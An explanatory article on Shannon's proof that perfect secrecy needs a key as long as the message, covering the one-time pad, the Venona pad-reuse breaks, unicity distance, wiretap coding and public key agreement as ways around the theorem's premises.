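# Shannon's perfect-secrecy limit and the turn to computational security

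## Ciphers, keys and eavesdroppers

Cryptography is the study of how to communicate in the presence of an adversary, and its oldest task is to keep messages secret. Much of its mathematical theory goes back to 1945, when Claude Shannon, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote a classified report called *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*. Diffie (2015) traces both Shannon's 1948 paper founding information theory and his 1949 paper on secrecy systems to that report. Shannon proved that a cipher which reveals nothing about a message needs a secret key at least as long as the message. Modern encryption routinely protects gigabytes of data with a key of 128 or 256 bits. This is possible because it only aims to prevent an eavesdropper with realistic computing power from learning anything useful, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

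AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, later took a similar step. Their early theoretical schemes for supervising powerful AI systems through debate assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, and later schemes assumed that it was limited.

### The parts of an encryption scheme

An encryption scheme consists of three procedures. Key generation picks a secret key at random. Encryption takes the key and a message, the plaintext, and produces a scrambled version, the ciphertext. Decryption uses the same key to recover the plaintext from the ciphertext. The sender is traditionally called Alice, the receiver Bob, and the eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext Eve. Alice and Bob share the key in advance, and Eve does not have it. Katz notes in *Cryptography* that Alice and Bob may also be one person at two different times, encrypting a hard drive today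 and reading it next month.

The scheme must be correct, meaning that for every key k and message m, decrypting the encryption of m under k gives back m. Correctness alone provides no secrecy. Barak's textbook chapter *Cryptography* gives the example of a scheme that ignores the key and sends the plaintext unchanged, so both Bob and Eve can always read it.

A cipher should stay secure even if Eve knows how it works. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs' principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Shannon expressed the same idea as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern form, in which security depends only on the choice of keys and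 everything else is treated as public.

Kerckhoffs's reason was practical, since by "the system" he meant the tables, code books and machines, which have to pass through many hands and could be captured in any engagement. A key is small, and the correspondents can change it. Barak adds that they must choose it at random, because any fixed rule for choosing keys is part of the method, and Eve will eventually work it out.

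### Trying every key

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter k places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. The key k is a number from 0 to 25. Suppose Eve intercepts ZLUK OLSW UVD. She knows the method, so she shifts the letters back by every possible amount and reads the results. Part of her list looks like this:

| Key tried | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | UGPF JGNR PQY |
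| 6 | TFOE IFMQ OPX |
| 7 | SEND HELP NOW |
| 8 | RDMC GDKO MNV |
| 9 | QCLB FCJN LMU |

This is exhaustive key search. It works only if there are few enough keys to try and the eavesdropper can recognise the right one. Here the right key is recognisable because the message is in English, and almost all strings of letters are gibberish. A wrong key turns the ciphertext into some other eleven-letter string, which is very unlikely to make sense.

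Eve may be unable to recognize the right message if it is very short. The ciphertext HTQI decrypts to FROG with key 2 and COLD with key 5, and no other key gives an ordinary English word. Eve has tried every key and still doesn't know which word Alice sent. More computing power would not help her, because the ciphertext doesn't contain the answer.

Having many keys is necessary for security but not sufficient. A substitution cipher replaces each letter with a symbol according to an arbitrary table, and for 26 letters there are about 4 × 10²⁶ tables, far too many to try by hand. Mary, Queen of Scots, used such a cipher to write to Anthony Babington about a plot against Elizabeth I. Barak recounts that Elizabeth's spies read the messages anyway. A given letter always becomes the same symbol, so the most common symbols probably stand for the most common letters, and a codebreaker can reconstruct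 the table piece by piece without trying every possible table.

### Measuring what Eve learns

Conditional probability gives a way to describe Eve's position after she sees a ciphertext. The probability of A given B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B:

Pr[A | B] = Pr[A and B] / Pr[B]

Suppose Alice sends one of three code words. Eve knows from experience that Alice sends FROG half the time and COLD and FISH a quarter of the time each. Alice encrypts with a shift cipher, choosing one of the 26 keys at random, and Eve sees HTQI. The probability that Alice sends FROG and picks the key that turns it into HTQI is 1/2 × 1/26, or 1/52. For COLD it is 1/4 × 1/26, or 1/104. No shift turns FISH into HTQI, so for FISH it is 0. The total probability of seeing HTQI is 3/104, and dividing each word's probability by this total gives Eve's new probabilities of 2/3 for FROG,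 1/3 for COLD and 0 for FISH.

Entropy condenses this kind of uncertainty into one number. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all of them, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Before the interception, Eve's uncertainty about the code word was

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Afterwards it is 2/3 × 0.585 + 1/3 × 1.585, or about 0.92 bits. The ciphertext was worth roughly 0.58 bits to her.

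All of that gain came from ruling out FISH. FROG is still twice as likely as COLD. If Alice had only ever sent FROG or COLD, Eve's probabilities would not have changed, and even this weak cipher would have kept the message completely secret. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a fresh random key bit for every bit of the message, provides the same secrecy for any set of messages of equal length.

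Entropy also measures how unpredictable a key is. A key of n bits, each chosen by a fair coin toss, has n bits of entropy, and a random shift of the alphabet has log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Entropy depends on how the key was actually chosen, so a key can have far less of it than the design intended. Barak describes how a programmer in 2006 removed a line from the OpenSSL package distributed with the Debian operating system. For the next two years, the only unpredictable input to the package's random numbers was the process ID, a label the computer gives each running program. Linux systems then had about 32,000 possible process IDs by default, which provided at most about 15 bits of entropy. An attacker could therefore easily find even a long key by trying every process ID.

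### Feasible and infeasible computation

Kerckhoffs disagreed with officers of his day who argued that a field cipher need only hold out for three or four hours because orders soon go out of date. He pointed out that a besieged commander's message to the relieving army stays sensitive for longer than a day, and that an enemy who has solved one message can instantly read every other message under the same key. But the first of his six requirements, in Petitcolas's translation, is that the system be "substantially, if not mathematically, undecipherable". This allows a cipher that an enemy could break in principle but never will in practice.

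Making this precise requires a line between feasible and infeasible work. Computer scientists draw it by asking how the number of steps grows with the size n of the input. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, up to a constant factor. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, multiplies the work by a constant each time n goes up by one. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the two compare as follows:

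| n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 56 | 0.18 milliseconds | 2.3 years |
| 128 | 2.1 milliseconds | 1.1 × 10²² years |
| 256 | 17 milliseconds | 3.7 × 10⁶⁰ years |

Real ciphers use the last three key sizes. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977, has 56-bit keys. A thousand such machines, testing one key per step, could try them all in about 20 hours, and Katz reports that cryptographers consider the cipher insecure partly for that reason. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard of 2001, takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. A billion machines would need about 10¹³ years to try every 128-bit key. Each extra key bit doubles the work of exhaustive search while adding almost none for Alice and Bob.

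In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell call an adversary "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time. This convention is convenient, partly because a polynomial-time procedure that calls another one a polynomial number of times still runs in polynomial time. It is also crude, because a procedure that takes n³⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient even though nobody could run it on an input of useful size.

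A result from October 2026 shows that a better growth rate may not make an algorithm faster in practice. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables meets a list of conditions, called clauses, each involving three variables. Many researchers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any true exponential, though the bound is still far above polynomial. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at almost the same time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm does nothing cleverer than exhaustive search until there are at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could ever store.

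P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some procedure solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a procedure can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. To check a proposed group, a program looks up 44,850 pairs. To find one by brute force, even among just 1,000 users, it might have to try more than 10²⁶³ groups. With the group size fixed at 300, this search is technically polynomial, with an exponent of about 300, but the formal problem lets the group size vary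 along with the network. Fortnow notes that tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, meaning that a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for all.

Keys can also be easy to check but hard to find. If Eve has a ciphertext and its plaintext, she can test a proposed key with a single decryption, but she may have no better way to find the right key than to try them all. If P equalled NP, she could find keys about as easily as she checks them, provided the proof came with a fast enough algorithm. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

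Whether P equals NP has been an open question since it was formulated in 1971. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it after a related algebraic conjecture was proved. Computer scientists agree much less about when a proof will come. Aaronson now thinks one is not far off, while Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see it. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that any particular cipher is safe, so cryptographers work from hardness assumptions, which are unproved claims that no feasible algorithm solves some specific problem.

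### How to read an impossibility theorem

Shannon's result about key length is an impossibility theorem. It proves that a goal cannot be achieved while all of a list of premises hold. Anyone who still wants the goal has to give up at least one premise. The proof then no longer applies, but the goal may still be impossible for some other reason.

Dropping a premise of an impossibility proof can make the task possible or leave it impossible, and geometry has an old example of each. It has been proven that nobody can trisect an arbitrary angle, or construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Archimedes knew how to trisect any angle with two marks on the straightedge, but squaring the circle remains impossible even with a marked one.

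Complexity theorists read their own negative results this way. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, describes "barrier" results, which show that a given technique cannot prove a given statement, and treats them as a reason to look for new techniques. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, counts three proven barriers around P versus NP, each ruling out a whole family of proofs. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic conjecture that had raised Aaronson's confidence. Researchers had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. One of the barriers, natural proofs, seemed to stand in the way. On Aaronson's first reading, the new arguments get around it because they end in a diagonalization, an old technique that the barrier does not cover. P versus NP is still open.

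A security definition can also contain unnoticed assumptions, which attackers may be able to exploit. Katz and Lindell describe provably secure encryption schemes that engineers built into smart cards. Attackers measured how much electricity the cards drew while encrypting and worked out the keys from the fluctuations. The proofs were valid, but they covered only adversaries who see ciphertexts, not those who can also measure power use.

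Shannon's theorem assumes, among other things, that the eavesdropper has unlimited time and that the cipher must not leak even the slightest information. If cryptographers relax both assumptions, the theorem no longer rules out short keys, but a secure cipher with short keys may still not exist. Katz notes that every proof that a scheme meets the relaxed standard currently relies on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard.

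## Why perfect secrecy needs a key as long as the message

Shannon first stated the limit on key length in *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum dated 1 September 1945 and stamped Confidential. He published most of the cryptographic part as *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The memorandum is about twice as long as the paper, and for decades hardly anyone looked at it closely. In *Preface to Claude Shannon’s A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (2015), Diffie admits that he borrowed a copy and did almost nothing with it for thirty years, because he thought it was the 1948 information theory paper with extra examples about ciphers. He later realised that Shannon had first worked out the basic ideas of information theory in order to analyse ciphers.

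Shannon distinguished practical secrecy, which concerns how much work it takes to break a cipher, from theoretical secrecy, which concerns what an enemy with unlimited time and manpower could work out from the ciphertext. The key-length theorem is about theoretical secrecy.

### Two definitions of perfect secrecy

A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext leaves Eve's probabilities exactly where they were. Write M for the message and C for the ciphertext. Then for every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur,

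Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m].

This must hold whatever probabilities Eve starts with. Shannon anticipated a purist's objection that Eve still learns that Alice sent something. He answered it by adding a blank message, which Alice encrypts and sends whenever she has nothing to say. Eve can also see the ciphertext's length, so cryptographers normally apply the definition to messages of one fixed length.

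The definition mentions Eve's beliefs, which Alice doesn't know. Shannon removed them with Bayes' rule, which follows from the formula for conditional probability:

Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m] × Pr[C = c | M = m] / Pr[C = c]

For any message m that Eve thinks possible, the left side equals Pr[M = m] exactly when Pr[C = c | M = m] equals Pr[C = c]. So the chance of seeing c must be the same whichever of these messages Alice encrypts. This depends only on the cipher, so anyone can check it without knowing what Eve expects.

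Perfect secrecy also means that Eve cannot tell which of two messages a ciphertext encrypts. *Perfect Secrecy and its Limitations* (Barak, 2010) presents this as a game. Eve names two messages, Alice tosses a fair coin to decide which one to encrypt, and Eve looks at the ciphertext and guesses. Under perfect secrecy, both messages produce the same ciphertexts with the same probabilities, so Eve is right half the time whatever she does. Conversely, if a cipher is not perfectly secret, there are two messages and a ciphertext c such that the first message produces c with probability p and the second with a smaller probability q. Eve names those two messages, guesses the first whenever she sees c, and tosses a fair coin otherwise. She wins with probability 1/2 + (p − q)/4, which is more than half.

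The shift cipher from the previous section shows both outcomes. FROG and COLD can each encrypt to any of the same 26 ciphertexts, with probability 1/26 for each, so Eve can only guess between them. FROG and FISH have no ciphertexts in common, so she can always tell them apart.

### The one-time pad

The one-time pad passes this test for every pair of messages. It uses XOR, written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Alice draws a key k of n random bits, one for each bit of the message m, and sends m ⊕ k. Bob XORs what he receives with the same key and gets (m ⊕ k) ⊕ k = m, because XORing a bit with itself gives 0.

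For two-bit messages, the whole cipher fits in a table:

| Message | Key 00 | Key 01 | Key 10 | Key 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 01 | 01 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 00 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 |

Suppose Eve thinks that Alice will send 00 with probability 1/2, 01 with probability 1/4, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/8 each. She intercepts 10. Each row of the table contains 10 exactly once, so for each message, exactly one of the four keys would have produced it. The probability that Alice chose 00 and that key is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. For the other three messages it is 1/16, 1/32 and 1/32. Dividing each of these by their sum, 1/4, gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which are the probabilities Eve started with, so she has learned nothing about the message.

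The proof for n bits is the same. For any message m and ciphertext c, exactly one key, m ⊕ c, turns m into c. Alice picks that key with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which doesn't depend on m.

Banning the key 00 because it leaves the message unencrypted would make the cipher worse. Eve would then know that the message is never identical to the ciphertext, so on seeing 10 she could rule out 10 as the message.

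Shannon called the cipher the Vernam system, after the engineer Gilbert Vernam. He described it for letters, with Alice adding a random number from 0 to 25 to each one. He also showed that every perfectly secret cipher with equally many keys, messages and ciphertexts has the same structure as the table above. Exactly one key turns any given message into any given ciphertext, and all the keys are equally likely.

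### Proving the limit by counting

Suppose a cipher has fewer keys than messages. Eve intercepts a ciphertext, decrypts it with every key, and lists the results. Each key gives one message, so the list has no more messages than there are keys, and at least one possible message is missing. Alice cannot have sent the missing message, because Eve would have recovered it when she tried Bob's key. Its probability has dropped to zero, so the cipher isn't perfectly secret.

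A perfectly secret cipher therefore has at least as many keys as messages. With n-bit keys and L-bit messages, 2ⁿ must be at least 2ᴸ, so n must be at least L. The argument relies only on Bob being able to decrypt, so the limit still holds if Alice adds randomness of her own to the encryption.

Shannon observed that under any one key, different messages must give different ciphertexts, so there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. Perfect secrecy requires that any given message can encrypt to each of those ciphertexts. Each one takes a different key, so there must be at least as many keys as messages.

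### Proving it by entropy

Counting keys treats a key that Alice almost never uses the same as any other. The entropy proof instead measures how unpredictable the key is. It uses the conditional entropy H(M | C), which is Eve's remaining uncertainty about the message M after she sees the ciphertext C, averaged over the ciphertexts she might see. The claim is that under perfect secrecy, H(M) = H(M | C) ≤ H(K), where K is the key.

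| Step | Why it holds |
| --- | --- |
| H(M) = H(M \| C) | Perfect secrecy: Eve's probabilities don't change, so neither does her uncertainty |
| H(M \| C) ≤ H(M, K \| C) | Being unsure of the message and the key together is at least as much uncertainty as being unsure of the message |
| H(M, K \| C) = H(K \| C) + H(M \| K, C) | Uncertainty about a pair is uncertainty about one part, plus what remains about the other once that part is known |
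| H(M \| K, C) = 0 | Correctness: the key and the ciphertext together determine the message |
| H(K \| C) ≤ H(K) | On average, extra information never increases uncertainty |

If Alice's message could be any string of L bits with equal probability, H(M) is L. An n-bit key has at most n bits of entropy, so perfect secrecy requires L ≤ H(K) ≤ n. A long key can still have too little entropy if it is chosen badly. The Debian keys of the previous section had at most 15 bits of entropy, so they could perfectly hide at most 15 random bits, whatever their length.

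For n possible messages, the key needs at least log₂ n bits, even when some messages are much more likely than others. If Alice says yes 90% of the time and no 10% of the time, H(M) is only about 0.47 bits, so the inequality alone would allow a key shorter than one bit. But perfect secrecy does not depend on how likely Eve thinks each message is, so a cipher that perfectly hides this answer would also hide one that is equally likely to be yes or no, which takes a full bit of key. *Error Free Perfect Secrecy Systems* (Ho, Chan and colleagues, 2012) derives this tighter bound by adding an independence assumption to the entropy proof. Shannon pointed out that Alice can use less key on average by compressing a long text before encrypting it, but the length of the compressed text depends on its content, and Eve can see the length.

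Perfect secrecy requires a key with enough entropy, but such a key does not guarantee it. In a running-key cipher, Alice adds the letters of a book to the letters of her message, so the key is as long as the message and may be just as unpredictable. Shannon noted that codebreakers can still usually find a unique solution.

### Tolerating a small error

Perfect secrecy requires that Eve win the guessing game with probability exactly 0.5. A probability of 0.500001 would be acceptable in practice, but allowing it would not make a much shorter key possible if Eve has unlimited computing power.

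A cipher with n-bit keys and (n + 1)-bit messages has keys one bit too short for perfect secrecy. Eve chooses two messages, m₀ and m₁, and receives the ciphertext of one of them. She decrypts it with all 2ⁿ keys and guesses m₀ if m₀ appears among the results, and m₁ otherwise.

If Alice sent m₀, Eve is always right, because the real key is one of those she tries. If Alice sent m₁, Eve is wrong only when some other key happens to turn the ciphertext into m₀. Her list has at most 2ⁿ entries and there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible messages, so the list covers at most half of them. For a fixed m₁, an m₀ picked at random is therefore on the list at most half the time. Some particular m₀ must do at least as well for Eve as this average. It cannot be m₁ itself, which is always on the list. Eve names that m₀ alongside m₁, and she wins with probability at least

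1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

Barak proves the one-bit case with a slightly different count and compares the resulting advantage of 1/4 with the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ a cryptographer might have hoped for.

If the key is t bits too short, the list covers at most a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of the messages, and Eve wins with probability at least 1 − 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾, which is 87.5% when the key is two bits too short and more than 99.95% when it is ten bits too short. A 128-bit key is almost eight million bits too short for a one-megabyte message.

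Dodis, in *Shannon Impossibility, Revisited*, turns the same attack into a general bound. He gives Eve a random message together with a string that is either its encryption or unrelated to it. She tries every key and reports a match if any of them decrypts the string to the message. For a real encryption she reports a match unless decryption fails, which Dodis allows to happen with probability γ. For an unrelated string, each key has at most a one in |M| chance of producing the message, where |M| is the number of messages, so she reports a match with probability at most |K| / |M|, where |K| is the number of keys. If the cipher is secure up to an error ε, these two probabilities can differ by at most ε, and therefore

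|K| ≥ |M| × (1 − ε − γ).

With perfect decryption and an error of one in a million, this saves at most 1.4 millionths of a bit of key.

Dodis also considers the opposite compromise, in which Eve's time is limited but she must gain no advantage at all, and shows that it fails too. For any message and ciphertext, there is an Eve who checks whether she has been given that exact pair, which takes no longer than reading them. If every such Eve gains nothing, each ciphertext is equally likely whichever message was encrypted. This is perfect secrecy, so the original limit applies. A cipher with a short key can therefore be secure only if Eve's time is limited and she is allowed some advantage, however tiny. Cryptographers had long taken this for granted, but Dodis could not find a clean written proof. The note's other title is *Beating Shannon requires BOTH efficient adversaries AND non-zero advantage*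 (2012).

The entropy proof gives a similar trade-off in bits. Dodis shows that if Bob can always decrypt, the key's entropy H(K) is at least the message's entropy H(M) minus the average number of bits Eve learns. So if the message is uniformly random and the key is k bits shorter, Eve learns at least k bits on average.

### Using a pad twice

Encrypting two n-bit messages with the same n-bit pad amounts to encrypting one message of 2n bits with a key half as long. The theorem rules out perfect secrecy, and here the leak is easy to see. If Eve XORs the two ciphertexts, the key cancels:

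(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

With letters, Eve subtracts instead. Suppose Alice sends HELP and later SEND with the same four key letters. Eve numbers the alphabet from 0, subtracts the second ciphertext from the first, and gets 15, 0, 24, 12. The 0 shows that both messages have the same second letter. If she guesses that the first message was HELP, subtracting these numbers from it gives SEND, a real word, which supports the guess. If she guesses COLD, she gets the meaningless NONR. Each message is in effect a running key for the other, and Shannon had noted that codebreakers can usually solve running-key ciphers.

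Soviet intelligence made this mistake during the Second World War. Its clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then added random digits from a one-time pad. The United States Army had been collecting the telegrams since 1939 but began to study them only on 1 February 1943, in a project later called Venona. That October, Lieutenant Richard Hallock found signs that some pages of the pads had been used more than once. The *Cryptologic Almanac*'s *VENONA*, a short history from the National Security Agency (NSA), gives the number of duplicated pages as about 35,000 and attributes the duplication to the pressure of the German advance on Moscow. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, says the reason is unknown and wartime pressure is only a probable explanation.

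The manufacturer sent the copies to users far apart, who had no way of noticing. But a page used for routine trade messages could then turn up again in the spy traffic. In an internal history for the NSA, Benson and Phillips (1995) describe how the codebreakers looked for such pairs, which they called a depth of two. The codebreakers needed the trade message only to help them remove the key, so its content didn't matter to them.

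Even then they had only numbers from an unknown codebook, not Russian text. The linguist Meredith Gardner rebuilt enough of the codebook to start reading messages in 1946, and analysts continued the work until 1980. They read all or part of about 3,000 messages, which helped identify Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg as spies.

How much they could read depended largely on how often pages had been reused. NSA's *Venona Story* gives these figures for the telegrams that the Soviet intelligence station in New York sent to Moscow:

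| Year | Share readable |
| --- | --- |
| 1942 | 1.8% |
| 1943 | 15% |
| 1944 | 49% |

There was very little duplication in 1942 and more in each of the next two years, though the 1942 and 1943 messages also used a harder codebook. The published translations mark a passage "unrecovered" if analysts could in theory have read it but had too little text to work with, and "unrecoverable" if the Soviets had used the pad correctly, so that further work could not have helped.

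### How much ciphertext determines the message

Perfect secrecy fails if the key is too short, but Eve may still be unable to tell which message Alice sent. Shannon defined the unicity distance as the amount of ciphertext she needs before only one sensible solution remains.

Shannon's estimate depends on redundancy, the amount by which a language falls short of random letters. A random letter carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Modern estimates put English at about 1.5 bits per letter, because much of it is predictable from context, which leaves a redundancy D of about 3.2 bits. Only a fraction of about 2⁻ᴰᴺ of all N-letter strings is sensible English. If there are 2ᴴ equally likely keys, where H is the entropy of the key, and each wrong key turns the ciphertext into an effectively random string, then about 2ᴴ⁻ᴰᴺ wrong keys give a sensible message. This number drops to one when N = H/D.

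A substitution cipher on 26 letters has 26! possible tables, and log₂ 26! is about 88 bits. Dividing 88 by 3.2, the redundancy of English in bits per letter, gives a unicity distance of about 28 letters.

Shannon got 27, but by a different calculation. He put the redundancy of English at only 0.7 decimal digits per letter, or about 2.3 bits, which would give 38 letters. He then allowed for the fact that a short message doesn't use the whole table. A passage of 27 letters typically contains about 14 different ones, so only about 60 of the 88 bits of key come into play, and 60 divided by 2.3 is 26. The modern calculation counts the whole key, but it also credits a short text with redundancy that only builds up over long passages. These two errors roughly cancel. (The introductions to both the report and the paper reach "about 30" by a third route, which relies on a slip: they put log₁₀ 26!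 at about 20, and as Diffie points out, it is about 27.)

Shannon's evidence agreed with his estimate. With 30 letters, a substitution cipher nearly always had a single solution, and with 20 it was usually easy to find several. He also worked through a shift cipher by hand, using a phrase picked at random from a book. The phrase began in the middle of the word "increases". After four letters, two readings were left, the correct CREA and the incorrect PERN. PERN was more likely, at 63%, until the fifth letter ruled it out.

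Shannon suggested using the unicity distance to judge claims of secret messages, such as the ciphers that enthusiasts saw in Shakespeare's plays. If the text is no longer than the unicity distance, the solver may have read the solution into it.

The formula also shows why removing redundancy helps. If every string of letters were an equally sensible message, D would be zero and Eve would never find the key of a substitution cipher, however much she intercepted. Shannon called a cipher "ideal" if Eve can never narrow the possibilities to a single solution. Such a cipher is still not perfectly secret, because a short key leaves her with only a short list of candidates. He thought ideal ciphers were impractical for real languages, since they would have to match the language's statistics closely, but he noted that deleting the vowels before encrypting would increase the unicity distance considerably.

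### Tampering and the cost of the attack

Shannon's theorem is about secrecy, and a perfectly secret cipher may offer no protection against tampering. Suppose Alice answers a question with one bit, 0 for yes and 1 for no, and encrypts it with a one-time pad. Anyone who can alter the ciphertext on its way to Bob can flip the bit and reverse her answer without knowing what it was. Bob will not notice, because every ciphertext decrypts to a valid message. To detect changes, he needs a message authentication code, a tag that Alice computes from the message with a secret key. Dodis, Fuller and Golovnev (2013) show in *Optimality of One-time MACs and Shannon Impossibility* that such codes also have a minimum key entropy.

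The theorem also doesn't imply that ciphers with short keys are easy to break. The attack that wins the guessing game 3/4 of the time must try up to 2ⁿ keys, and Barak's *Cryptography* points out that the proof yields no faster method. By the unicity formula, about 40 letters of English are enough to determine a message encrypted with a 128-bit key. Eve could read it if she had unlimited computing power, but no real eavesdropper could try 2¹²⁸ keys.

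## Which assumption of Shannon's theorem to give up

A 128-bit key can protect a long message only if at least one premise of Shannon's theorem fails. The theorem assumes that Eve has unlimited computing power, receives an exact copy of the ciphertext and can store all of it. It also assumes that Alice and Bob share nothing but the key, and that secrecy must hold whatever Eve expects the message to be. Cryptographers have tried dropping each of these:

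| Premise dropped | Approach | What must hold instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited computing power | Computational cryptography | Some problem is too hard for Eve to solve |
| An exact copy of the ciphertext | Wiretap coding | Eve's line is noisier than Bob's |
| An exact copy of the ciphertext | Quantum key distribution | Eve cannot measure photons without disturbing them |
| Unlimited storage | Bounded storage | Eve cannot record all of a very fast broadcast |
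| Nothing shared but the key | Key agreement by public discussion | Alice, Bob and Eve receive the same random signal with different errors |
| Any expectations about the message | Entropic security | Eve has little chance of guessing the message beforehand |

Nearly all of these approaches also leave Eve a tiny advantage. Dodis showed that this is unavoidable if the only other change is to limit her time.

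### A noisy line for the eavesdropper

Shannon assumed that the enemy has any equipment needed to record the transmitted signal. In *The Wire-Tap Channel* (1975), Aaron Wyner of Bell Laboratories instead studied an eavesdropper whose tap is noisy.

Suppose Bob receives every bit correctly, but each bit Eve receives has an 11% chance of being wrong. Alice can then send Bob a secret bit without a key. To send a 0, she sends a random string of 20 bits with an even number of 1s. To send a 1, she sends a random string with an odd number. Bob counts the 1s to recover the secret. Eve can count them too, but each error switches her count between even and odd, and she doesn't know how many errors she has. She guesses the secret correctly with probability (1 + 0.78²⁰)/2, or about 50.3%. With 50 bits instead of 20, her advantage over blind guessing drops to about two in a million.

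This code is wasteful, because it spends 20 bits on one. It works because many different strings stand for the same message and Alice picks one of them at random, a technique that TU Berlin's *The Wiretap Channel* calls random binning. Wyner worked out how efficient such codes can be. If Bob's line is perfect and Eve's flips each bit with probability p, Alice can send up to h(p) secret bits for every bit transmitted, where

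h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.11 this is almost exactly 0.5, so 1,000 transmitted bits can carry 500 secret ones. The other 500 carry Alice's random choices, which fill the capacity of Eve's line. If Eve could work out the secret bits, she could then also work out the random ones, and she would have received more information than her line can carry.

If Bob's line is noisy too, the limit in this simple setting is the capacity of his line minus the capacity of Eve's. With error rates of 5% for Bob and 20% for Eve, that is 0.714 − 0.278 = 0.436 secret bits per transmitted bit. If the error rates are swapped, the limit is zero.

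In *The Gaussian Wire-Tap Channel*, Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman (1978) proved the same rule for radio-like channels and found that a stronger transmitter helps only up to a point, since Eve also hears it better. If Eve's noise is twice as powerful as Bob's, Alice can never send more than half a secret bit per transmission. They also warned that secrecy is lost if Alice overestimates Eve's noise by a few decibels. The best application they could suggest was protecting a computer terminal against someone picking up its stray radiation, which might be tens of decibels weaker than the real signal.

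Alice therefore has to know something about an eavesdropper she cannot see, who may buy a better antenna or move closer. Ozarow and Wyner's *Wire-tap channel II* (1984) requires her to know less, only the maximum number of bits Eve can see. Eve chooses which of Alice's bits to look at and receives them without errors. If Eve misses even one of the 20 bits in the code above, she learns nothing about the secret.

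Wyner's definition of secrecy was also weaker than Shannon's. He required only that the leak per transmitted bit shrink towards zero, as *Principles of Physical Layer Security in Multiuser Wireless Networks* (Mukherjee, Fakoorian and colleagues, 2010) points out. A code that leaks 1,000 bits out of a million and 10,000 out of a hundred million would qualify, even though the total leak keeps growing. Later work showed that Alice can keep the total leak close to zero while sending at the same rate.

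### Agreeing on a key in public

Suppose that Alice and Bob share no secret and can only talk over a public line, which Eve can hear but not alter. Jost, Maurer and Ribeiro note that they provably cannot agree on a key that is secret from an Eve with unlimited computing power. The argument is short if the protocol always gives Alice and Bob the same key. What Alice says depends only on her private random choices and what she has heard so far, so Eve can list every set of choices that would have made Alice say what she did. With any of these sets, Bob would have heard the same conversation and could have computed the same key, and Alice's key must match his. Eve can therefore compute the key from any entry on her list.

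In 1993 Ueli Maurer, a cryptographer at ETH Zurich, showed that Alice and Bob can agree on a secret key over a public channel if they also have related random data, even if Eve's data are better than theirs. For example, if a satellite broadcasts random bits, Alice and Bob might each receive 20% of them wrongly, and Eve, with a larger antenna, only 15%. Bob's copy would then differ from Alice's in 32% of places and Eve's in 29%, so Eve would start with a closer match to Alice's copy than Bob has.

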